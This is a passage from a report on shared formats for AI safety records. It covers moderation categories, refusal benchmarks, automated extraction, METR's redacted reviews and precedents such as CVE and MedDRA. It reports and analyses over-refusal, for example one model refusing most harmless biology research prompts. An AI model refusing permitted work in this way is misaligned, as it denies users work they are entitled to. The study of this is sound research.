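This small test doesn't show that a new category would improve the responses. Egal and Taskin warn that a detector would also flag many ordinary complaints about parents. The guards they examined can only block, filter or refuse, which would be a bad way to treat a child asking for help. But a named category would let companies measure how their models respond and report the results.

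### Different boundaries within one category

Two systems can use the same category but apply it to different content. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared how seven systems score hate speech: two moderation services, four general language models and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

The researchers built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. A typical hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, added a hostile phrase and sometimes ended with a call to action. The researchers could change only the group. They also wrote positive and neutral sentences about the groups. Scores run from 0 to 1.

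| Sentences | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 0.943 (Mistral's moderation service) | 0.514 (Perspective) |
| Hateful, about "woke people" | 0.943 (Mistral's moderation service) | 0.417 (OpenAI's moderation service) |
| Hateful, about Christians | 0.970 (Mistral's moderation service) | 0.588 (GPT-4o and Perspective) |
| Positive, about "alt-right members" | 0.957 (Mistral's moderation service) | 0.000 (GPT-4o) |

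For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation between the systems was more than 0.2.

Some of these gaps could be differences of scale, which a converter could fix, but no converter can fix a gap where two services rank the same sentences in a different order. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, which is higher than its average for hateful sentences. OpenAI's service scored the same positive sentences 0.03, far below its average for hateful ones. Mistral's score seems to depend on the group mentioned, and OpenAI's on what the sentence says about the group.

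The services also turn scores into decisions at different points. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flags text from about 0.40 and Mistral's from about 0.629. OpenAI's service would therefore flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both as hate speech, but Mistral's would not. For the general language models, the threshold also depended on the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had thresholds of almost zero for some slurs, so they flagged nearly every sentence that contained those slurs.

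The researchers tested models from 2024 on English template sentences, which are less varied than real hate speech. They also deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, and a shared definition might have brought their answers closer together. It probably wouldn't have removed the disagreement, because people who follow the same definitions disagree too. In *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), 12 people labeled conversations using one written taxonomy, and agreement was about 74%. The taxonomy also had a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous cases, which a yes-or-no record would have to count as safe or harmful.

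### How a refusal reaches other software

A business that builds on Heron needs its software to recognise a refusal, for instance to pass the customer to a person. The model may decline in ordinary text, which the software has to interpret. A filter may replace the answer with a marker, or the interface may return an error. Separate moderation services return scores instead. OpenAI's and Mistral's also return a yes-or-no decision for each category, while users of Perspective make that decision themselves.

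Two studies counted blocked answers differently. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) counted each marker showing that a filter had blocked the content as a direct refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excluded the 2% of requests that returned an error from its analysis of refusals. If Heron declined 30 of 100 requests in its own words and a filter blocked another 20, the first method would give a refusal rate of 50% and the second 30%.

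The marker also doesn't show whose filter blocked the answer. Weidener and colleagues attribute it in different places to Anthropic's own interface and to AWS Bedrock and OpenRouter, two services that provide access to many companies' models. They therefore treat their Anthropic results as describing the whole service, including any filters, and not the model alone. A more useful signal would have separate fields for who declined (the model, the developer's filter or the host's filter), whether the problem was in the request or the answer, and which harm category applied.

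### What a refusal rate hides

RefusalBench tests whether models refuse the right requests in biology. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task is the same kind of protein design, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Weidener and colleagues put each prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026. For most of the models, three other models then judged each answer on a scale with five levels:

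1. Compliance, with no restrictions.
2. Partial compliance, which leaves out something substantial.
3. Indirect refusal, which deflects the request or answers a narrower one.
4. Direct refusal.
5. No real response, for example because the answer is off-topic or incomplete.

To measure how well a model tells risky requests from harmless ones, the study uses Youden's J:

J = refusal rate on the highest-risk prompts − refusal rate on the harmless prompts

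A model scores 1 if it refuses all of the first and none of the second, and 0 if it refuses both at the same rate, even if that rate is high.

| Model | All prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Highest-risk prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
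| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi has the highest refusal rate of the 19 models but ranks thirteenth on J, while Grok ranks seventh on refusal rate and first on J. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.5. It did not improve on the highest-risk prompts because Opus 4.5 already refused all of them.

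J counts every refusal of a highest-risk prompt as correct, but those prompts are written as legitimate research, so a model that helps with some of them may be making a reasonable choice. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with openly harmful aims, and Gemini refused 96% of those. If these replace the highest-risk prompts in the formula, Gemini's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, and Gemini moves from eighth place to second.

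The RefusalBench paper defines "strict refusal" in three ways. The term covers direct refusals and non-responses in the methods section, direct and indirect refusals in the results tables, and all three in the supplement's description of the main study. On the highest-risk prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini gave 27.2% direct refusals, 14.9% indirect refusals and 3.8% non-responses, so its refusal rate is 31.0%, 42.1% or 45.9%, depending on the definition. Readers can calculate all three rates because the paper publishes the share of responses at each level, which is a good reason for other developers to publish the same breakdown.

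A single refusal rate also hides partial answers. Gemini partially complied with 64.3% of the highest-risk prompts, which a yes-or-no measure would count as non-refusals. Nine of the 18 leading models in the study refused fewer than half of these prompts and gave partial help with at least a tenth of them. That help could range from harmless background to a full protocol with a disclaimer, and the study didn't measure which kind the models gave.

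### Reasons for declining

Developers need to know why a model declined a request, because the remedies differ. They may need to add a tool if the model couldn't do the task, or change a policy if it judged that it shouldn't. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy of 16 refusal categories around this distinction in *Cannot or Should Not?*, but found that the categories couldn't be mutually exclusive. For example, a text-only model asked for a graphic image both can't and shouldn't produce it.

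RefusalBench also has 16 reasons for refusal, but they are a different set, which includes safety policy, potential misuse, biosecurity, legality, privacy, inability and the need for professional advice. Li and colleagues use only four categories: no stated reason, inability, company policy and ethics.

These lists are difficult to convert into one another. Von Recum and colleagues left out a category for ethical objections because it overlapped too much with the others. Li and colleagues, who tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests, put 70% of refusals in their ethics category. Software couldn't reclassify those refusals under von Recum's older taxonomy without the original answers.

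The results for Anthropic's models show how much the rules for coding refusals matter. In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues recorded "safety policy" as the reason for 99.8% of these models' refusals. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. The two studies used different prompts, but much of the gap probably comes from how they treated answers that a filter blocked. Weidener and colleagues automatically assigned "safety policy" to every blocked answer, and in their follow-up test filters produced the overwhelming majority of Anthropic's refusals. Li and colleagues excluded blocked answers. The 99.8% may therefore mostly reflect the researchers' labelling rule rather than reasons the models gave. A record should show whether the reason for a refusal came from the model, a filter or a later reader.

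### Shared vocabulary and shared policy

With a shared vocabulary, Northlake and its competitors would report categories, degrees of compliance and reasons in the same terms, but they could still refuse different requests, which a shared policy would not allow.

The best argument for a shared policy is that an attacker can choose the most permissive model. Three models in RefusalBench refused only 1.3% of attempts with the openly harmful prompts, so another company's strict refusals may do little to stop someone who can switch. This supports a common minimum for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The argument is much weaker for ordinary requests, where differences between companies can be useful. If Opus 4.7 refuses a biologist's harmless request, the biologist can try another model, but that wouldn't help if every company had copied the same mistake.

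A broad shared policy would also apply its writers' values in countries that may not share them. Singapore's list of protected traits wouldn't suit every country. The Chinese guard model Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which many users outside China wouldn't want a chatbot to avoid. Weidener and colleagues cite Pan and Xu's finding that models from China refused politically sensitive requests in Chinese more often than other models did. Von Recum and colleagues acknowledge that even a simple rule like "refuse illegal requests" gives different results in different places.

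A shared vocabulary influences what people measure, since they tend to measure what has a category. But each company can still report that a category isn't part of its policy.

Some guard models take the policy as an input instead of using a fixed list of categories. The operator writes definitions in ordinary language, and the model applies them to each request. Chua and colleagues gave RabakBench's own definitions to one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, so they didn't need to map its categories to the benchmark's. It scored 81.7 on average, about the same as the 82.3 for Qwen3Guard, which used its own fixed categories. Ghosh and colleagues found that their guard models handled unfamiliar policies better after extra training on keeping conversations to a set topic.

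This approach lets a bank in Singapore and a school in Brazil use the same software with different rules. However, their records marked "hate" could then mean different things, so each record would need a link to the exact version of the policy applied.

Some developers already publish model specs, which are documents that describe how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) proposes a taxonomy for these documents. Developers could use the same headings and put different rules under them. Northlake could then report that Heron declined 192 of 200 fraud requests under version 3 of its policy, and the bank could look up what version 3 counts as fraud.

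## What a common format would recover and what it would not

A link to version 3 of Northlake's policy doesn't help the bank if Northlake never recorded which version it tested, or doesn't share the result. A useful record meets four conditions: somebody recorded the information, software can read it, the terms mean the same to both sides, and it reaches the reader. A simple model shows how these conditions combine.

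### Multiplying the four shares

Take all the facts a reader needs, such as scores, settings and dates. The share of them that the reader can use is

usable share = recorded × readable × same meaning × delivered

Each factor is a share of what is left after the factors before it. "Readable", for example, is the share of the recorded facts that software can read. The percentages in the table are invented. The last column assumes a perfect common format, which raises "readable" and "same meaning" to 100% and leaves the other factors unchanged.

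| Main problem | Recorded | Readable | Same meaning | Delivered | Usable now | Usable with a perfect format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 90% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 14.6% | 81% |
| Record-keeping | 5% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Secrecy | 90% | 30% | 60% | 5% | 0.8% | 4.5% |

In every row, the format multiplies the usable share by 1 / (0.3 × 0.6), or about 5.6. A supporter could truthfully cite that figure in all three cases, but readers in the last two would still lack more than 95% of what they need. A format alone cannot raise the usable share above recorded × delivered.

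In practice, a common format may change what companies record and publish. A required field can prompt a company to record something new, while a company that dislikes comparisons may publish less once they become easy. The model also counts each fact separately and equally, though a comparison may need several facts together. If it needs five, and each has an independent 80% chance of being usable, the chance of having all five is only 33%. The model also counts a misread fact the same as a missing one, although a misread fact can do more harm.

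The factors are also hard to measure from outside, because a reader can rarely tell from a blank field whether a fact was never recorded or was recorded but not published. The low fill rates in Every Eval Ever therefore mostly reflect the combined effect of two factors, "recorded" and "delivered".

### Where each kind of record fails

| Record | Main failure | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Many lack safety results | Recorded or delivered |
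| Evaluation results | Most lack important test settings | Recorded or delivered |
| Risk thresholds | Similar wording covers different capabilities | Same meaning |
| Flaw reports | Few developers receive them through a shared channel | Delivered |
| Incident reports | Victims and other developers may hear late or not at all | Delivered |
| AI labels | Platforms look in the wrong part of the file | Readable |
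| Refusal categories | One label has different boundaries in different systems | Same meaning |

A common format would help most with AI labels, where mismatched signals may explain about three quarters of the failures in the platform audit. It would also make model cards more consistent, since they now use 97 names for usage information, but it wouldn't supply the missing safety results. For risk thresholds and refusal categories, it would help only if developers accepted shared definitions or at least linked to their own. Fixing the remaining failures would mostly require better record-keeping, disclosure or delivery.

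### Translation by language models

The number of converters a common format saves may not matter if language models can read any developer's PDF and fill in any schema. The bank could then choose its own fields without waiting for developers to agree on theirs.

*AI Transparency Atlas* shows that automatic reading can be cheap. For each of 50 models, its software searched the web for information on topics such as jailbreaks. Three language models then labelled the information on each topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label was used. The paper reports a total cost of less than $3 for 23 subsections per model, although its table lists 36. At 23 subsections per model, that is 1,150 decisions at about a quarter of a cent each.

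This is much less than a translation. The software might label Northlake's fraud testing "detailed", but it wouldn't extract the 8 or the 200. Its accuracy is also unknown, because the researchers validated it only by running it on many kinds of models. They didn't compare its labels with a person's or report an error rate.

Voting cannot replace that check. If each of the three models erred independently in 10% of cases, the majority would be wrong in about 3%. But all three receive the same search results, so if the search misses a document, they will probably all return "absent".

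Other research did measure errors, and some of the results are encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared language models with specialists who read papers on microbes and cancer. On most questions, the models left out only minor points, but on questions about method they often failed to consider sample size or possible errors in the papers. Such details often determine whether two safety scores are comparable.

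Omissions are a common problem elsewhere too:

- *HUGO-CS* (2026) tested extraction on 20 papers about cold spray, a way of coating metal. The software extracted 77 experiments, of which 69 matched records made by hand. It missed about 11 others, often because their results appeared only in figures.
- Zhang and colleagues had language models write model cards from research papers for their MetaGAI benchmark. The best model left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards, and giving it the project's other documentation barely helped. The models were small or from 2025, and software had drafted the reference cards.
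- In *ArticleMiner* (2026), omissions made up 59–83% of GPT-4o's errors. Checking the output against a schema removed some invalid entries but couldn't recover values that the model had never extracted.

Extracting data from tables and charts, where developers often put their scores, is especially error-prone. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) checked the passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited as evidence. Between 6% and 8% didn't match the source, but the rate fell to about 1% when the study excluded tables and figures. The software that converted the PDFs to text may have caused some of the mismatches.

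The leading models of late 2025 could not complete long forms. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave six of them a 369-field schema for company filings, and none produced a valid file. For another type of document, a validator would have accepted 90% of the files, but the pass rate for their contents was only 12.5%.

*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer systems do much better. The best of the 18 tested, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's coding tool, extracted 61 of 100 documents without an error, and its average score for individual values was 93%. The two figures differ so much partly because one misread rule can spoil many values. In one hotel statement, for example, a rule on page 22 changes which bookings count as "hosted", and a system that ignores it can get 27 of 168 values wrong. A safety report can cause the same problem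 if it gives "refusal" a special meaning on one page and lists refusal rates on another.

This test probably makes extraction look worse than it usually is. The researchers generated the documents to be hard, and many systems score above 95% on older tests. Nobody measured how well people would do on it. The researchers work for a company that sells one of the tested tools, though that tool came third.

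Accuracy also costs more than the *Atlas* paid. The best system cost 41 cents a page, so processing a 200-page system card would cost about $82, over a thousand times what the *Atlas* paid per model. That is still cheap compared with a specialist's time, but every reader would have to pay it again and check the result.

Automatic translation is therefore good enough to find passages and draft a record for a person to check. It is a risky basis for a decision that depends on one number, though this may change quickly as models improve. For test logs, Batzner and colleagues' converters are simpler because they follow fixed rules, so one correction can fix the same mistake in every record. Northlake's harness already stores Heron's score and settings as separate values, so it makes little sense to put them in a PDF and then use a language model to extract them.

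### What perfect translation would still miss

If nobody recorded whether Heron's filter was on, even perfect translation software cannot recover that fact. A language model may supply a plausible answer anyway, and people make similar mistakes. METR, which independently assesses AI risks, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February and found that the report had counted a missing answer as a negative one in a survey about using the model (METR, 2026).

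Ferguson and colleagues' scoring method avoids this by distinguishing between a value, an explicitly empty field and a missing field. A translated safety record should do the same. When a fact is missing, the record should also show whether the original document lacked it or the software failed to find it.

Translating records into a common format can't restore distinctions that the original taxonomy never drew, unless somebody kept the original text. Suppose Northlake files 300 conversations under "self-harm" and deletes the text. A regulator then asks how many of the users wanted instructions, which OpenAI's moderation service counts separately. Software could estimate the number from the proportion among another company's users, but Northlake's users may be different. If Northlake had kept the text, a language model could probably sort all 300 conversations in minutes. This is a good reason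 to keep the text where privacy rules allow it.

Withheld evidence is a different problem, because it exists and somebody can read it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR had interviewed staff and seen data on training and computing power, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

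METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders can't check this.

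The UK parliament has run into this limit. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White refused for the company on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026, same title).

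In the model, "delivered" is high for METR and low for the committee, although the evidence is the same. METR could use the evidence in whatever form Anthropic kept it, and a better schema wouldn't get it to the committee. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of a report that the public could read only with redactions.

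A common format could at least make the gaps easier to see. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states in the report that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

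If companies used standard fields to record what they withheld, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it, readers could compare their redactions. Some descriptions would still be vague, because METR found a few of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the withheld information.

### Measuring the loss directly

An auditor with access like METR's could estimate the four shares by listing 100 facts that outside readers want, looking for each in a company's own files and noting the first condition that the fact fails. The auditor could then distinguish facts that nobody recorded from facts that the company withheld, which outsiders can't do.

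A randomised trial could then measure how many errors the format itself causes. For example, 30 auditors could each answer 20 questions, such as which of two chatbots helped with more fraud requests. For each question, an auditor would randomly receive either the developers' original documents, the same documents with a language model to search them, or a record in a shared schema. All three would have to contain the same facts, or the trial would also measure the effect of disclosing different facts. The researchers would need to run the underlying tests themselves to know the right answers. They should also include some questions that the documents can't answer, to see how often auditors draw a conclusion anyway.

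If errors fell from 20% with the original documents to 10% with the schema, about 200 answers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial's 600 answers would be just enough. A real trial might need more, because answers from the same auditor tend to be similar. If auditors did as well with the language model as with the schema, the case for agreeing on a common format would be much weaker.

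In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts looked for mistakes in AI answers first unaided and then with a list of error types. They rarely caught invented citation details unaided, but specific kinds of invented information were among the errors they found most often with the list. Because the unaided round came first, some of that improvement may have come from practice. Randomizing the order would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of the list.

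The trial should also time the auditors and use both short and long documents. People needed about 8 hours to fill in Ferguson and colleagues' 369-field schema for one company filing, but less than an hour for each of the simpler documents. The time saved by a shared schema might therefore range from minutes to days per audit.

A trial comparing FLARE-AI with developers' own flaw report forms could measure each stage of the time to repair. Researchers would record when they sent each report, when the developer received it, when staff reproduced the flaw and when staff fixed it. A better format should mainly shorten the time until staff reproduce the flaw.

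## What happened to common formats in other industries

Until somebody runs trials like these, the best evidence comes from industries that adopted common formats years ago. Software security, company accounting and drug safety still depend on theirs, despite errors and inconsistent entries. P3P, a common format for websites' privacy policies, failed.

### One name for each software flaw

In the 1990s, makers of security tools kept their own databases of software flaws and chose their own names for the flaws. One flaw in web server software had 10 names and descriptions, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). If an administrator's scanner used one name and a supplier's warning used another, the administrator couldn't be sure the supplier's fix was for the flaw the scanner had found.

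*A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* recounts that MITRE had trouble combining results from several security tools into one picture of its own networks, and comparing new tools before choosing any. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) proposed a single list of names, which became Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each flaw has one number, such as CVE-1999-0067, and MITRE mapped the numbers to the matching entries in each tool and database. The list was therefore a crosswalk built on a very small common format. Vendors had to agree only on whether two entries described the same flaw, not on how serious it was.

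The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Rival vendors sat on its editorial board and staffed the launch stand together, as the CVE Program later recalled. No law required them to take part. MITRE worked with vendors to put CVE names in their security warnings, and vendors advertised their products as "CVE-compatible". *Use of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Vulnerability Naming Scheme*, a guide by Mell and Grance for NIST, soon described CVE as widely accepted across the industry.

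The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, funds the central list of CVE records. People who submit flaws do so voluntarily and without pay (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, *Position*, 2024). NIST adds details to these records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). About 300,000 users downloaded NVD data in one month in spring 2026 (Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database*, 2026). This is good evidence that people need the records, though it doesn't show how many attacks the shared names have prevented.

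### Severity scores from different raters

Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate how dangerous a flaw is, which its CVE number doesn't show. A rater answers eight questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether a user has to do something first. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.

One answer can change a flaw's severity rating. Suppose a flaw lets a malicious web page run an attacker's code, is easy to exploit and does serious damage. Under version 3.1 of the formula, it scores 8.8 ("high") if the rater decides that the damage stays within the part of the system that has the flaw, and 9.6 ("critical") if the rater decides that it spreads further.

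Raters often disagree when they score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score common types of flaw. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% said the attack came over the network and 30% said it was local. For one in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% chose network. The official examples support the majority in both cases, but 30% of the participants had never read the documentation.

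Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. The problem seems to lie more in the questions than in the raters, because unclear metrics explained errors better than inexperience did. In the survey, 85% of users found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General ran a stricter test. Three of its specialists scored 69 flaws, with two of them working separately on each flaw. They gave the same eight answers for only 8 flaws, or 12%. That figure sounds worse than it is, because one different answer out of eight counts as a failure. If two raters agree on each question with an independent probability q, the chance that they agree on all eight is

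q⁸ = 0.12, so q ≈ 0.76

They could therefore have agreed about three quarters of the time on each question. The office also tried an AI model and found it similarly inconsistent, so automatic scoring may not solve the problem. The test didn't include NIST's own analysts. NIST objected that they train for several months and that it double-checks every score.

CVSS raters record their eight answers in a short string next to the score, so a reader who sees 8.8 in one database and 9.6 in another can find the answer that differs. Readers can't do this when a flaw report gives only a rating of "high severity".

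### The NVD backlog

The CVE list takes less work to use because NIST's analysts add a severity score, the type of flaw and a list of affected products to each record, which NIST calls enrichment. In February 2024 the contract for this work lapsed, and enrichment almost stopped. NIST said it would clear the backlog by the end of September. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General calculated that meeting that deadline would have required enriching about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

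NIST's analysts spent most of their time naming the affected products and versions. NIST keeps a dictionary of standard product names so that a company's software can match a new flaw to the programs the company runs. Even large software companies struggled to write entries in the right form, and NIST's analysts had to redo them. Vendors could suggest additions to the dictionary only by email. CISA began enriching records itself in May 2024 but stopped adding product names that December, partly because they took so long. Every Eval Ever has a milder form of this problem, since it contains two spellings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

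The delay got worse because NIST's system had no field to show who had supplied each detail. For months, NIST refused to import CISA's work in case it looked like NIST's own. The two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times, which cost NIST about $200,000.

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to complete every record in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It now adds detail only to those that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the submitter has given one. NIST (2026) attributed the change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that month, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, including with AI (Poireault,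 *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

New CVEs have continued to appear in large numbers, though the total is uncertain. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports more than 67,000 for 2026 by mid-September, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports more than 100,000 two months later. Both can be right only if the monthly rate roughly doubled or the two totals count different things. The dates in the records may not resolve the discrepancy, because MITRE has acknowledged wrong publication times in 87% of its recent records (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*).

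In its improvement plan, published in September, CISA promises better data. Tom Alrich, who works on product identifiers, told Starks that the plan leaves out the most important problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable name for the software. A company's scanner can't match such a record to the software the company owns, even if the record has a valid CVE number.

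### The 2025 funding scare

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal contract to run the CVE list would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract that night (Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025)). MITRE said that it now had "incremental funding" (Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025)). Hartman, a senior CISA official, later denied that money had been the problem and called it a matter of contract administration.

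Whatever the cause, the CVE list, which security teams around the world relied on, had come within a day of losing its only contract. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) describes a new group formed to remove this single point of failure. In January 2026, the programme's board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes reported by CSO.

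In Congress, a planned amendment to the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials worry that rigid rules would make the programme harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

The NVD's funding has been just as insecure. In the 2023 financial year CISA supplied nearly $3.8 million, about half of the database's budget, and then didn't renew its support. The whole budget was therefore under $8 million. That is very little for a database that so many companies have built into their software, but no user had a strong reason to pay for it when it was free.

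### Company accounts in XBRL

US listed companies used to file their accounts only as documents, and investors or data firms copied the figures out. XBRL tags each figure and records its currency, period and precision, so software can collect the revenue of a thousand companies without anyone copying it out by hand. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) invited companies to try the format from 2005, but only around 100 did. In 2009 it made XBRL compulsory, starting with the largest 500 or so companies and reaching the smallest in 2011.

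The SEC had already committed $54 million to rebuilding its filing system and completing the lists of tags. Companies pay for the tagging. Small companies paid an average of about $5,500 a year in 2017, 45% less than in 2014, according to a survey by the American Institute of CPAs, an accountants' body that had supported XBRL from the start.

The effects on investors were mixed. *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate* (Blankespoor, Miller and White, 2014) found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies that had just adopted the format. Traders demand a wider gap when they fear that the other side knows more, so the tagged data may at first have helped mainly investors who had the tools to use it. *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) later found that small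 investment firms gained ground on large ones after the mandate. The benefit may have spread gradually as software improved.

XBRL also affected what companies disclosed. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes after the SEC made them tag footnotes in detail, even though tagging made the figures easier to compare. Those companies already had a legal duty to publish accounts, so an AI developer with no such duty might well react differently.

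Errors were common at first. Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010), in *Does It Add Up?*, checked early filings from about 400 large companies and found that a quarter contained figures that didn't add up. Custom tags caused a different problem. A company can invent a tag if no standard one fits, which is sensible for unusual items. But the same group found in *Flex or Break?* (2011) that about 40% of the custom tags they examined duplicated a standard tag. Software that looked for the standard tag would miss those figures, even though the filing was valid XBRL.

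US bank regulators had a much better start with the same format, XBRL. From 2005, banks had to run the regulators' checks and deal with any failures before the filing system would accept a report. The regulators' joint council, the FFIEC, reported in *Improved Business Process through XBRL* (2006) that 95% of first filings then met its requirements, compared with 66% under the old system. The council was describing its own project, and it had changed the filing process along with the format, so the improvement can't all be credited to XBRL. The checks probably mattered more than the tags. Banks also couldn't create custom tags, because every bank filled in the same form.

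### Drug side effects in E2B and MedDRA

In the early 1990s, drug companies reported suspected side effects to regulators in several countries on different forms and with different medical vocabularies. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies write common guidelines, agreed on a common format and taxonomy. The format, E2B, dates from 1997 and specifies the fields of a report about one patient. The taxonomy, MedDRA, followed in 1999 and supplies the medical terms for those fields. It now has more than 20,000 main terms in 27 broad classes.

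Drug companies pay for the MedDRA taxonomy through a subscription that rises with their revenue, and regulators use it for free. This funding is more stable than CVE's because it comes directly from the users who earn money from drugs. Drug companies also have to use MedDRA, since the EU has required them to report electronically since 2005 and the US since 2015.

A company can now send the same case to many regulators without rewriting it, and the World Health Organization has been able to pool tens of millions of reports. It's hard to separate the format's effect from that of the reporting laws and computer systems that arrived with it. The format hasn't made doctors and patients report everything they see. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that typically about 94% of side effects went unreported.

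The same case may be reported several times. A patient taking two companies' drugs might tell both companies, while the hospital writes to the regulator and a doctor publishes the case in a journal. Brinker and Beitz (2002) found that 28 of 141 US reports of a blood disorder in people taking quinine were duplicates. E2B has a field for a worldwide case number, but it helps only if the second reporter knows which number the first one used. Otherwise, staff have to match cases by age, sex, dates and drugs, and privacy rules often require removing some of those details.

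Coders also record the same problem inconsistently. If a patient complains of a racing heart, one coder might choose "palpitations", another "tachycardia" and a third "heart rate increased". These are separate main terms in MedDRA, and the third belongs to a different class because it describes a test result. Thirty reports of one problem could therefore look like three separate problems, each too small to attract attention. MedDRA's maintainers publish standard groups of related terms to help researchers find all 30 reports.

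A vague code can hide a serious harm. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, the manufacturer coded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) recoded the original records with MedDRA and found more suicidal behaviour than the published paper had reported. MedDRA's terms for suicidal behaviour are more precise than those in the older vocabulary the manufacturer had used, but a coder can still choose a vague term in any taxonomy. Le Noury's team could correct the record only because the original descriptions still existed.

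Changing a widely used format is slow. ICH finished the guide to the current version of E2B in 2012, and the EU made that version compulsory in 2022.

### P3P and false privacy claims

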